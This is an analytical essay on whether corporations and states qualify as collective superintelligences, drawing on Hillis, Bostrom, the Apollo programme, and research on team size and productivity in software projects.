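# Whether corporations and states count as collective superintelligences

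## The claim and the three kinds of superintelligence

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general kinds of thinking. People mostly use the word for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do not exist yet, but some writers argue that corporations and states are already superintelligences because they do things that no individual could do. For example, a company can design and build an airliner, and a state can collect taxes from tens of millions of people.

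The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate, reserves the word for something far more capable than any existing organization. The disagreement matters because, if companies and states qualify, people have a long record of creating intelligences greater than their own and trying to control them, and that record may hold lessons for AI. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an article from the AI research group AI Impacts, proposes to examine organizations for this reason. It cautions that organizations may be an unrepresentative sample of possible superhuman systems, since fences can hold people in but will do less to stop software from spreading, and nobody can take a human mind apart into modules and recombine them.

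### Hillis's case

The strongest version of the claim comes from *Emergences*, a talk that the inventor and computer scientist Daniel Hillis gave for the website Edge. Hillis (2019) argued that even without AI, there are already intelligences far stronger than people in some dimensions and much weaker in others, and gave corporations and nation states as examples. He thought they were probably not conscious and allowed that they may be "very dumb" in some ways, so his claim does not require a company to beat a person at everything.

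Hillis reached this view through biology. Simple things repeatedly organize themselves into more complicated things: chemicals into cells, cells into animals, people into societies. He observed that each new level eventually develops a separate apparatus for handling information. Cells have DNA, animals have neurons, and societies have writing, legal systems and computers. On this account, a corporation is a further level of organization, a hybrid of people and technology, and its members may find it as hard to perceive as a cell would find the animal it belongs to.

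His evidence is what corporations get done. They follow the details of bills through Congress as no individual can, and he thinks this helps them influence government more successfully than individuals do. They also hold together at a size most earlier companies could not manage, partly because software now enforces policies that a clerk might once have quietly ignored.

They also pursue goals that nobody inside them chose. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) described governments and corporations as semi-autonomous constructions whose goals never quite match their designers' intentions. In 2019 he attributed this to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Under this law, a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. A corporation has more states than any one person, so by Hillis's reasoning no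 founder, shareholder or customer can fully control it.

Ashby's law is not enough to support Hillis's claim that large organizations are intelligent. Their complexity explains why they are hard to steer, but not how well they think. The weather also has more possible states than any person, and nobody can control it, but that does not make it intelligent.

In the discussion after the talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik accepted that intelligences larger than the individual exist but doubted that anything new was happening. She pointed out that Josiah Wedgwood's pottery works already imposed uniform policies on its workers in the eighteenth century. She also suggested that even a community of foragers might count as a superintelligence compared with one of its members. This gives Hillis only limited support, because if a small band of foragers qualifies, the word no longer identifies anything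 special about corporations and states.

The personal essay *The other superintelligence* reports that its author cannot think of a reasonable definition of "intelligent agent" that would exclude a human collective. There may be none, but that would show only that groups are intelligent agents, and a dog is arguably one too. The dispute is about how far, and in what respects, groups surpass a single person.

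### Speed, quality and collective superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book separates three ways in which an intelligence could be "super".

Speed superintelligence is a system that does what a human mind does, but faster by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Bostrom imagines a mind that runs ten thousand times as fast as a human brain. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A translator who needs 500 hours for a novel would finish it in three minutes at that speed, with the same strengths and weaknesses as before.

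Quality superintelligence is thinking that is better than human thinking in kind and at least as fast. Bostrom explains it by comparing humans with other animals. Some elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than human brains, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, but none of these animals can reason abstractly to more than a very limited degree. They lack something other than speed or numbers. Similarly, people with congenital amusia cannot recognize simple tunes, although they think normally in most other respects. A hundred of them listening together would still miss a tune that one ordinary listener would recognize at once. There may be talents that all humans lack, and a mind with those talents would have an advantage that no number of people could match by working together.

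Collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Collective intelligence is a group's overall ability to solve problems, however high or low. Bostrom's example of collective intelligence is a hamburger chain, where different staffs run different restaurants. He argues that groups do well at problems that people can divide into parts, work on in parallel and check separately.

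The step from there to superintelligence is enormous. A 50 per cent increase in the world's population would not be enough. He gives MegaEarth as an example that would be enough. It is an imaginary planet with today's communication technology and a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is a genius of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth's seven quadrillion inhabitants include 700,000 of them, all alive at once.

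*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, illustrates the distinctions with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. The post also questions whether collective superintelligence is a separate way of being intelligent, since it looks more like a means of being faster or doing better things. This doubt seems right, because "speed" and "quality" describe how a system performs, while "collective" describes how it is put together. Asking whether a company is a collective superintelligence therefore means asking what its many minds add to the speed, amount or quality of its work.

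None of the definitions requires wisdom. Bostrom describes an organization that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but neglects a catastrophic risk and collapses. It would still have been a collective superintelligence if its problem-solving ability had been high enough. Foolish decisions by real governments therefore do not, by themselves, refute Hillis's claim.

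### Bostrom's two verdicts on companies

Bostrom has answered the question twice, on different grounds. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in almost every field, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with others. He wrote that companies and the scientific community do not meet this definition because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields, even though they perform tasks that no individual can. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

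The complaint that companies are not intellects is hard to assess. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might be an ensemble of networked computers, so having separate parts cannot disqualify a company, and he did not explain what else an intellect needs. The complaint about uneven performance has more force. A company can hold a conversation only through an employee, so the caller gets only that employee's quickness and wit.

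By 2014 Bostrom no longer required a superintelligence to be a single intellect. He described firms, work teams, academic communities, countries and even humankind as a whole as collective intelligences, but not as collective superintelligences, because his definition of superintelligence requires performance vastly beyond any current cognitive system. By "current" he meant the early twenty-first century. No existing organization can meet this definition, however capable it is, because it would have to outperform itself.

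AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, uses this scheme and concludes that corporations are superintelligent "only in a limited sense". They are strong where people can split the work into many human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone or selling coffee in thousands of places at once. They lack speed superintelligence, because no number of employees could program an operating system in one minute. The website argues that they also lack quality superintelligence, because ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

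Bostrom's threshold defines his term but does not measure how capable organizations are, and it leaves the original question largely unanswered for two reasons. First, the verdict depends on the date of comparison. Bostrom grants that present-day humanity could be regarded as approaching superintelligence relative to a Pleistocene (ice age) baseline, given a population at least a thousand times larger and the effects of language, cities, writing and printing. Second, his book also gives a general definition of superintelligence that uses the best individual human minds as the standard, which an organization could in principle exceed today.

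The higher threshold, above all present organizations, suits Bostrom's main concern, which is systems that would overtake humanity as a whole. A new system that only matched a large corporation would enter a world that already contains many large corporations. But this threshold is wrong for judging Hillis's claim, because he compares corporations with people.

### Three yardsticks

Much of the disagreement comes from switching between three comparisons. An organization might do better than an average person. It might do better than its best member, meaning the one who would do best at the task alone. Or it might do better than all present organizations, as Bostrom's 2014 definition requires.

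A group can often beat an average person easily. AI Impacts lists a series of experiments, most of which show groups outperforming individuals. In one of them, a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four and people working alone tried to solve reasoning and word problems. On the problems that anyone solved, the groups did substantially better, mainly because they succeeded much more often.

Such a result can look very different when the group is compared with its best member. Suppose that one member of a group of four can solve 90 per cent of some type of puzzle and the other three can solve 10 per cent each. Suppose also that their successes are independent and that everyone recognizes a correct answer. The average member solves 30 per cent. The group fails only when all four fail, so it solves 1 − (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of the puzzles, or about 93 per cent. That is about three times the average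 member's rate but only about 3 percentage points above the best member's. Almost all of the group's apparent intelligence comes from that one person, and the others contribute mostly by accepting that person's correct answers.

Comparing an organization with its best member is the most informative test of Hillis's claim. An organization that only matches its best member has found and used a clever person, which is valuable, but it has not produced thinking beyond human reach. The comparison with all present organizations becomes useful later, for organizations that might one day employ AI systems in place of people.

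Writers do not always distinguish the standards. Bostrom defines speed superintelligence by comparison with a human intellect, without specifying whose. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, restates the definition with a "typical" human mind. The difference hardly matters for a system thousands of times faster than anyone, but it can determine whether a committee counts as superintelligent.

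### Breadth, height and power

Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence require a very large advantage across many general domains. A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than any human, but nobody regards it as a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else.

Organizations often have the opposite profile. AI Impacts notes that a hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. But a patient with a heart condition sees the cardiologist, and a patient with a broken hip sees the orthopaedic surgeon, so the judgment each patient gets may be close to that of one well-trained specialist with good support. The range of things a large organization can do will always look superhuman, but this is not evidence that it does any of them better than the right person would.

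Intelligence is also distinct from power. Money, legal authority and physical force let an organization get its way without thinking better than anyone else. A company with a billion dollars will outbid a cleverer bidder who has a thousand, and a state can imprison a person who has out-argued it. Hillis tends to conflate the two. When Gopnik asked what distinguished modern corporations from Wedgwood's, Hillis first cited "a tip in power" and shortly afterwards "an explosion of their intelligence". Much of his evidence, such as corporations' ability to gather resources and keep their taxes low, concerns power at least as much as intelligence.

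His lobbying example shows how to distinguish them. A staff of analysts can do more cognitive work than one person, such as reading every bill before Congress and working out which clauses matter to the company. That work may change the law, and so may contributing to a legislator's campaign, but only the analysts' work counts as evidence of intelligence, because the contribution is spending.

Thinking ability can never be fully separated from power, since organizations can buy thinking with money and earn money by thinking. Power can also make up for poor judgment. One commenter on the AI Impacts article observed that a company's share price often rises when it corrects a mistake that outside investors had recognized for years. A firm that can survive such mistakes is powerful, but it is hardly thinking above the human level while it makes them.

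### Serial and parallel tasks

How far many minds can outdo one depends heavily on the structure of the task. A parallel task can be split into parts that people do at the same time. Bostrom's 1998 example was breaking a code by trying every possible key. Such a search would have suited a project of the time that hoped to use the idle computers of a hundred thousand volunteers, because each machine can try its own range of keys without needing anything from the others.

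In a serial task, each step depends on the result of the previous one. A treasure hunt is serial if each clue tells the players where to find the next. A hundred players may read a clue a little sooner than one player, but they cannot start on the fifth clue until they have found the fourth.

The same contrast appears between throughput, which is how much work a system completes in a given time, and latency, which is how long it takes to complete one item from start to finish. Suppose a cake takes an hour. A bakery with ten bakers, each with an oven, has a throughput of ten cakes an hour, but the first customer waits an hour. A single baker who could do everything ten times as fast would also produce ten cakes an hour, but the first would be ready in six minutes. In general, if one item takes a worker *L* hours, *N* workers side by side have a throughput of *N*/*L* and a latency of *L*, while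 one worker who is *N* times as fast has the same throughput and a latency of *L*/*N*.

*Superintelligence 5* applies this to looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. The post concludes that a comparable speed intelligence could do anything a collective intelligence can do, at least as well. To the objection that a group combines different knowledge and approaches, it replies that one fast system could adopt different approaches at different times. This reply works only if a single mind could acquire and hold everything the group knows, which is plausible for a small team but much less so for a company with thousands of specialists. In such a company, many minds may offer something that speed alone does not.

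High latency also explains Bostrom's remark about conversing with the scientific community. Scientists publish an immense number of findings every year, yet the community may need years to settle a particular question. Companies have a similar weakness, which *Superintelligence 5* illustrates with a shoplifter who takes some chewing gum from Target, the American retailer. An employee can try to stop the thief as quickly as anyone else could, but the company contributes no new thinking at that moment. Its managers spent months or years beforehand working out the procedures and incentives that put a capable employee in the shop, and at that slower work they were probably much smarter than one individual would have been.

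### A test for the claim

With these distinctions, evidence can count for or against Hillis's claim. For any task, the fair comparison is between the organization and its best member working alone with the same information, equipment, legal powers and deadline. As Bostrom points out, an ordinary person with unlimited time and paper could in principle carry out any computation that a machine can, so many of the practical differences between minds disappear without a time limit.

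The size of the gap then matters, and so does its source, which may be throughput, latency or the quality of the result. Corporations and states deserve to be called superintelligent compared with a person if they far outperform their best members on many general kinds of task, including serial ones. If they do so only on work that people can divide, "collective intelligence" is more accurate, however large the organization. Even if they passed this test, they would fall short of Bostrom's 2014 threshold, which requires a system far more capable than today's corporations and states.

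## Dividing work to make what no individual could design

Engineering provides the strongest evidence that organizations can think better than any of their members, a point that even critics of Hillis's claim accept. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, which warns against using companies as a model for superintelligent AI, grants that the best passenger aircraft Boeing could design would probably be far better than the best any one of its engineers could design alone. People in this debate often make the same comparison between SpaceX's rockets and what its best engineer could design alone.

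Neither example includes a measurement, because nobody has tested whether a lone engineer could design a modern airliner. But the history of flight shows how the gap between individuals and organisations opened. The engineer George Low wrote in *The Spaceships*, a chapter of a 1975 NASA book, that Orville and Wilbur Wright could design and build a whole aeroplane, including its engine, without help. That was no longer possible with the Apollo spacecraft, which Low had managed, because "no single person can keep all of its details in his head".

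### How an organization splits a design

Suppose a company wants an airliner that can carry 200 passengers 5,000 kilometres. Its designers first choose a basic concept, such as a single fuselage with an engine under each wing. The concept divides the aircraft into parts, and the designers write a specification for each one. Each engine, for example, must produce a certain thrust without exceeding a certain weight.

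Next, they define the interfaces, the places where parts meet. For the engine and wing, they specify the positions of the bolts, the forces the bolts must bear, and the supply of fuel and electricity. Once both teams agree on these details, the engine specialists can redesign a turbine blade without consulting the wing specialists, as long as nothing changes at the interface. Each team tests its own part against the specification. Engineers then join the parts in stages and test after each stage, because parts that work separately can still fail together.

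This procedure means no one has to understand the whole aircraft in detail. The wing designer needs to know how heavy the engine is, but not which alloy is in its blades. Even simple products draw on more expertise than one person is likely to have. AI Impacts cites *I, Pencil*, an essay about the many processes involved in making a pencil, each requiring skills that take a long time to learn.

### Simon's watchmakers and the clicking safe

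In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) used a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why dividing work is so effective. Both make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the small assembly he is working on.

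Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of interruption each time a part is added. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts without interruption, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million. Hora completes a ten-part assembly with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, although he needs 111 assemblies for each watch. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora.

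An exact calculation gives a ratio nearer 2,000. If *p* is the chance of an interruption, completing a run of *n* parts takes ((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1)/*p* attempted additions on average. That comes to about 2.3 million for one of Tempus's watches and about 1,170 for one of Hora's. Hora's watches are just as complex, so his whole advantage comes from how he arranges the work.

Unlike the watchmakers, who already know how the parts fit together, designers have to search for an answer. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tried combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 altogether. Each click confirms one part of the answer before the burglar knows the rest, as a good test of a component does for an engineer.

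Dividing the work therefore requires that people can separate the problem into parts and check each part before the whole is finished.

Real problems rarely separate perfectly. Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. He gave the example of a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room will even out within hours, while the rooms may take days to reach a common temperature. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently. Over a longer period, the other rooms affect it, but one temperature reading from each room is enough to predict how.

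Simon compared the boundaries between departments to the walls between these rooms, since employees communicate mostly with a limited number of colleagues. Similarly, engineers working on one part of a machine can ignore most of what happens in the other parts and track only a few totals, such as weight and power consumption. But the parts still affect one another, and an interaction that is safe to ignore for a week may matter by the time the machine is complete.

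### The Apollo spacecraft

The Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon in July 1969, used two spacecraft. The command and service module carried three astronauts to lunar orbit and back, and the lunar module took two of them to the surface. According to Low, the two craft together contained 4 million parts, 40 miles of wire and 26 subsystems, and engineers produced 100,000 drawings of them. North American Rockwell built the command and service module in California, Grumman built the lunar module in New York, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the guidance and navigation system.

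*Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a NASA history, reports that the number of contractor employees on the programme rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. At its peak, NASA's whole workforce included 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 in its own centres and 10,000 in universities, according to the agency's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*. According to Low, 150,000 people worked on the two spacecraft in the 18 months before the first crewed flight in October 1968.

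One rule Apollo's designers followed, Low explains in *What Made Apollo a Success?*, was to minimize the interfaces between complex pieces of hardware so that two organizations could work fairly independently. Only about 100 wires linked the spacecraft to the Saturn rocket that launched it, so one person could fully understand the link and deal with the effects of a change on either side. Low guessed that ten times as many wires would have required a hundred or even a thousand times as many people.

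His deputy Kenneth Kleinknecht wrote in *Design Principles Stressing Simplicity* that even fewer wires, 36, linked the two spacecraft. Formal documents defined what could cross each connection, and teams developed and tested subsystems independently before joining them. A single engineer could therefore understand how the rocket and spacecraft connected. Nobody could remember everything inside the spacecraft, so NASA relied on paper files that recorded where each part came from, who made it, which batch of raw material they used and how it performed in tests.

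Engineers tested individual parts first, then components, subsystems, groups of systems and finally the complete spacecraft. Low reported that 5 per cent of components that were otherwise ready for installation failed under vibration, and 10.3 per cent failed when exposed to heat and cold. If a craft relied on 100 untested components, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault, the chance that all of them were sound would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

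Dividing the work also let many teams solve problems at the same time. Apollo 10, the last flight before the landing, produced 38 anomalies in the two spacecraft, and engineers had about six weeks to resolve them before the next launch. One was an oscillating temperature in a fuel cell, which generated electricity. Specialists from NASA, North American and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney found that small disturbances could start the oscillation when the electrical load was high and the temperature low. They showed that the swings would stay within limits and worked out how to stop them. Low thought the fuel cell work might have taken a year or more as an ordinary research assignment, but the teams resolved all 38 anomalies in time.

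Low was describing his own programme's success, so his praise for its methods calls for some caution. But the scale of the machines and the number of faults the tests caught do not depend on his opinion of how the programme was managed.

### The Apollo 1 fire

The same programme had already shown how division can fail. On 27 January 1967, during a routine test on the launch pad, a fire in the command module killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. Investigators could not identify the exact cause, but Low described three mistakes that together made the fire possible.

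The cabin contained pure oxygen at 16 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure. In space, the pressure would have been 5 pounds per square inch, and materials would have burned roughly as they do in ordinary air. At the higher pressure, most nonmetallic materials burn explosively. Engineers had also put far too much nonmetallic material in the cabin, and they had controlled changes so loosely that investigators could not determine exactly what the spacecraft had contained.

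Many of the choices made sense separately. Moisture had damaged electronics on an earlier spacecraft, so engineers coated Apollo's electrical connections with a compound that insulated very well but burned in oxygen. Velcro helped the crew store their equipment. The hatch opened inward so that cabin pressure would help seal it, but this also helped trap the crew. The insulator, the Velcro and the hatch could each have passed a separate test of how well it did its job, but they were dangerous together in high-pressure oxygen.

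After the fire, Low set up a Configuration Control Board to examine changes to the design. Its members included senior engineers, an astronaut, a doctor, a scientist and managers from both main contractors. They asked how each change would affect other parts of the machine, the computer programs, the crew and the ground stations. The board reviewed items as small as a piece of plastic for the inside of an astronaut's ballpoint pen. Between June 1967 and July 1969 it met 90 times, considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341.

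These meetings show a limit to the division of labour. Building the spacecraft took tens of thousands of people, but questions that crossed the boundaries between their jobs went to a small group in one room, where Low made the final decisions. *Apollo Integration*, another NASA history, suggests that organization may have been NASA's biggest challenge. It attributes much of the programme's success to meetings where, for example, a lieutenant colonel and an engineer could settle a problem together, and notes that someone first had to bring them together.

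### Conway's law

An organization's boundaries can also keep it from considering some designs. In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the computer scientist Melvin Conway argued that organizations produce designs that copy the structure of their own communication. Fred Brooks later named this "Conway's law" in *The Mythical Man-Month*.

Conway starts from the fact that some group must have designed each part of a system. Groups whose parts connect must have communicated to agree on an interface, while groups whose parts do not connect had nothing to negotiate. A diagram of the communicating groups will therefore match a diagram of the connected parts, or be a simpler version of it if one group designed several parts. In one of his examples, a research company assigned five people to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, for the language COBOL,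 and three people to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

If Conway is right, managers rule out some designs as soon as they assign people to teams. For instance, the best aircraft might need a structure that serves as both wing and fuel tank, but separate wing and fuel departments that rarely talk are unlikely to propose it. One engineer who understood both subjects might see the possibility at once. Dividing the work could therefore make an organization worse than its best member at choosing the overall concept, even while making it far better at working out the details.

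The evidence in Conway's article is thin. Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected it because he had not proved his thesis, and he admits in a footnote that the claim may be trivial, depending on the definition of "meaningful negotiation". The influence can also run in the opposite direction. In Conway's account, designers choose a preliminary concept before they form teams, so the structure of the teams may copy that of the product. Apollo is consistent with both directions. Its two spacecraft had separate builders and few wires between them, but Low and Kleinknecht described the simple connection as a deliberate choice.

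### Breadth and height

A common objection to the engineering examples is that specialization widens the range of an organization's abilities without raising their level. A rocket company employs experts in engines, aerodynamics, structures and electronics, but it may answer any question about engines no better than its best engine designer would, just as each hospital patient gets the judgment of one specialist.

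This comparison overlooks how the specialists' work combines. A hospital's orthopaedic surgeon does little for a patient with a heart condition, but every airline passenger depends on the wings, engines and controls at the same time. An airliner is one answer to one problem, and if it uses less fuel and crashes less often than anything an individual could design, then the breadth of the company's expertise has produced a better answer.

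Apollo shows how an advance in one specialty can improve the whole. Engineers redesigned the command module's parachutes to carry an extra 1,000 pounds. The higher weight limit made it simpler and cheaper to change other parts of the module, which a parachute expert working alone would not have done.

The organization was also far more capable than its best member. The 150,000 people who worked on the spacecraft for 18 months contributed up to 225,000 person-years. Even if only 1 per cent of that was design work, the design alone would have filled more than 50 careers of 40 years each. A lone engineer with the same deadline would not have produced even a worse spacecraft.

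Much of this advantage is throughput, though, and no individual step needed to be beyond human ability. After the fire, the engineers learned to control the danger of fire at the pressure used in space, but they repeatedly failed to make the cabin fireproof in pure oxygen on the launch pad. Low credits the solution to Max Faget, the chief engineer in Houston, who suggested launching with 60 per cent oxygen and 40 per cent nitrogen and changing slowly to pure oxygen in orbit. The organization could test this idea and build a spacecraft around it, but a single clever engineer could come up with it.

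Large scientific collaborations follow a similar pattern. In July 2012 two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced that they had found a new particle, which further work confirmed as a Higgs boson. ATLAS and CMS, as the teams were called, each had about 3,000 scientists, who divided the work of building a detector, running it and analysing the data. The two detectors had different designs, so each team's results were a check on the other's. No physicist could have done this alone, and the result was a reliable answer to a single question. But posing the question did not require a collaboration, since Peter Higgs had predicted the particle in a 1964 paper he wrote alone.

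A design that no individual could match may still be far from the best possible. A commenter on the AI Impacts article argued that nobody knows how to write a contract that would reliably get a company to produce the best nuclear power plant humans could imagine. An outsider who could never design the whole plant might notice how to improve part of it.

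## Why adding people does not make thinking faster

Apollo's engineers resolved 38 anomalies in about six weeks by working on them at the same time, so an organization can finish some work much sooner than one person could. But speed superintelligence requires an advantage of several orders of magnitude.

Arbital argues that corporations have no basic speed advantage over the people in them, "since speed does not parallelize". This is true of a single step of reasoning, which a second person cannot speed up. But most projects contain many steps, and the time an organization saves depends on how many of them people can do at the same time.

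### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that the machine can divide among them. Amdahl's law, the formula that came out of this argument, applies equally to people. If *p* is the share of the work that people can do in parallel and *n* is the number of workers, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Suppose an audit takes one accountant 100 hours: 95 to check receipts and 5 to work out from the complete results what went wrong. Any number of people can check receipts at once, but one person has to do the final reasoning, so *p* is 0.95. Ten accountants would finish the receipts in 9.5 hours and the audit in 14.5, a speedup of about 6.9. A thousand would finish the receipts in less than six minutes, but the audit would still take about 5.1 hours, a speedup of about 19.6. Even an unlimited workforce could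 not exceed a speedup of 20, because the final reasoning would still take five hours.

The ceiling is 1/(1 − *p*), so it depends only on the serial share of the work. To finish a job 10,000 times faster than one person, as Bostrom's imagined fast mind would, an organization would need an enormous staff and a job in which no more than one hour in 10,000 is serial. A faster thinker does not have this limit, because it also does the serial work faster.

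Amdahl's law is less limiting when the job grows with the workforce, as the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988. Suppose the audit covers a huge company, with 95,000 hours of receipts and still only five hours of final reasoning. One accountant would need 95,005 hours and a thousand would need 100, a speedup of about 950, though the final reasoning would still take five hours. This helps explain why organizations look most impressive on enormous projects such as Apollo.

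### Brooks's law

Amdahl's formula assumes that training and coordinating extra workers takes no time. Fred Brooks learned otherwise in the 1960s while managing the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. When the project fell behind schedule, he added programmers, which he later concluded had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". He called this an "outrageous oversimplification", but thought it captured the general rule.

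Brooks gave several reasons. New programmers have to learn how the project works, and the people best able to teach them are already working on it. Some tasks also cannot be divided, which Brooks illustrated by saying that nine women cannot make a baby in one month.

Communication also takes more time as a team grows. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who could talk to each other. Five people form 10 pairs, and fifty people form 1,225, more than 120 times as many.

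A sensible manager will limit which pairs negotiate. If the fifty people work in ten teams of five, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 100 pairs within teams and 45 between leaders, for a total of 145 instead of 1,225. The saving depends on the kind of division Simon described, in which most interactions stay inside the parts. Otherwise, people in different teams will need to talk anyway, or their parts of the work will not fit together.

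This overhead can prevent added staff from getting a late project done on time. For example, ten programmers have 30 person-months of work left and a deadline in two months. They will need three months on their own, so their manager adds five people, expecting all fifteen to finish in exactly two.

Suppose, though, that each newcomer needs two months of training, contributes nothing in that time and takes up half of one experienced programmer's day. The team then completes only 7.5 person-months of work per month, so after two months it has done 15 and has 15 left. Suppose that from then on, coordinating the larger team takes up a tenth of everyone's time. The fifteen programmers complete 13.5 person-months per month and need another 1.1 months. They finish after 3.1 months, about three days later than the original ten would have, and the company has paid for about 47 person-months instead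 of 30.

The result changes if the manager acts earlier. With 60 person-months of work left, the original team would need six months. The enlarged team would still do 15 person-months of work in the first two months, then finish the other 45 in about 3.3 more months. It would save about three weeks but use 80 person-months of labor instead of 60. Under these assumptions, hiring saves time only if the original team is more than about 3.4 months from finishing.

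### Simulations and industrial projects

Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick built a much more detailed version of this calculation, which they described in *Software Project Dynamics* (1991). Their computer model simulated how hiring, training, communication, errors and schedule pressure affected one another over the life of a software project. They could therefore rerun the same project with different staffing decisions, which no real manager can do.

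In the simulation, adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. Adding them early was safer, because newcomers had time to make up for the work lost to training them. Brooks's law is therefore too strong as originally worded. The simulation's results also depend on its assumptions, such as how quickly newcomers learn, so it can show that the causes Brooks described are enough to delay a project, but not how often they delay real ones.

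*From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2015) reviews several decades of research on real projects. In the largest study it discusses, Comstock and colleagues (2011) examined more than 4,000 industrial software projects and concluded that "doubling the team size does not halve the time required". Another study, of 99 European Space Agency projects, found that productivity fell significantly as teams grew.

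Work by Adams and colleagues on open-source projects suggests that coordination effort rises unevenly as teams grow. It was similar across teams of fewer than ten. In somewhat larger teams it grew more slowly than the number of people, probably because the work split into modules. Beyond a critical size it rose steeply.

### The open-source dispute

Researchers can measure such effects in detail in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and modify. Sites such as GitHub store a dated record of every commit, a batch of changes that a programmer saves to the project. Two teams at ETH Zurich used these records to study how output grows with team size and reached opposite conclusions.

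In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (2014), Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi studied 164 software projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of commits with the number of active programmers in each. On average, output grew in proportion to the number of active programmers raised to the power 4/3, so doubling the group multiplied its output by about 2.5 and raised output per member by about 26 per cent.

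Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 projects with more than 30,000 programmers and 580,000 commits. They argued that the number of commits is a poor measure of output, since one commit may change a comma while another adds a whole feature, and large teams tend to split their work into smaller commits. They therefore counted the characters each commit inserted, deleted or replaced. They measured output weekly and counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member. Total output grew only in proportion to team size to the power 0.14, so doubling the team increased output by about 10 per cent.

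The studies looked at different kinds of projects, which explains part of the conflict. Scholtes and colleagues chose popular projects with at least 50 programmers, while 134 of the 164 projects in the earlier study had fewer than 50. Maillart and Sornette replied in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), where they limited the original finding to groups of no more than 30 to 50 people working at once and accepted that the opposite result may hold for larger projects.

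The measured decline also depends on who counts as a team member. Under the 295-day rule, someone who made one small change six months ago still counts, but may contribute nothing in a given week. Large open-source projects attract many such people, so their output per member will look low even if the active programmers are as productive as ever. When Scholtes and colleagues divided output only among the programmers active that week, output per programmer fell much less, by about 22 per cent for each doubling of the team.

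Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested these explanations by applying each method to both sets of projects. If the choice of projects had caused the whole disagreement, the two methods should have agreed on the same projects. The original versions of the methods still disagreed, as this table shows.

| Method | Mostly smaller projects (2014 study) | Larger projects (2015 study) |
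|---|---|---|
| Five-day windows, original | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Five-day windows, no filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Weekly output, original | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Weekly output, first 330 days removed | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

*Projects in which output grew faster than team size.*

The other two rows correct a bias that Gut and Goldman found in each method. The 2014 study averaged only periods in which the link between team size and output was statistically significant. This tended to discard periods in which extra programmers made little difference, so it exaggerated the benefit of a larger team. The 2015 study included each project's first months on GitHub, when a few founders may upload code that they wrote elsewhere over several years. A tiny team then appears to produce a huge amount in a week, which makes later, larger teams look unproductive.

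Even after both corrections, the methods disagree about many projects. A positive result would also not prove that adding people makes everyone more productive, because a serious bug or an approaching release may bring in more programmers and make each of them busier in the same five days.

Sornette and colleagues offered another explanation, which matters more for Hillis's claim. A few programmers write most of the code in a typical project, and a larger group is more likely to include such a programmer. Output per person could then rise with group size even without cooperation. Such a group might produce little more than its best member would alone.

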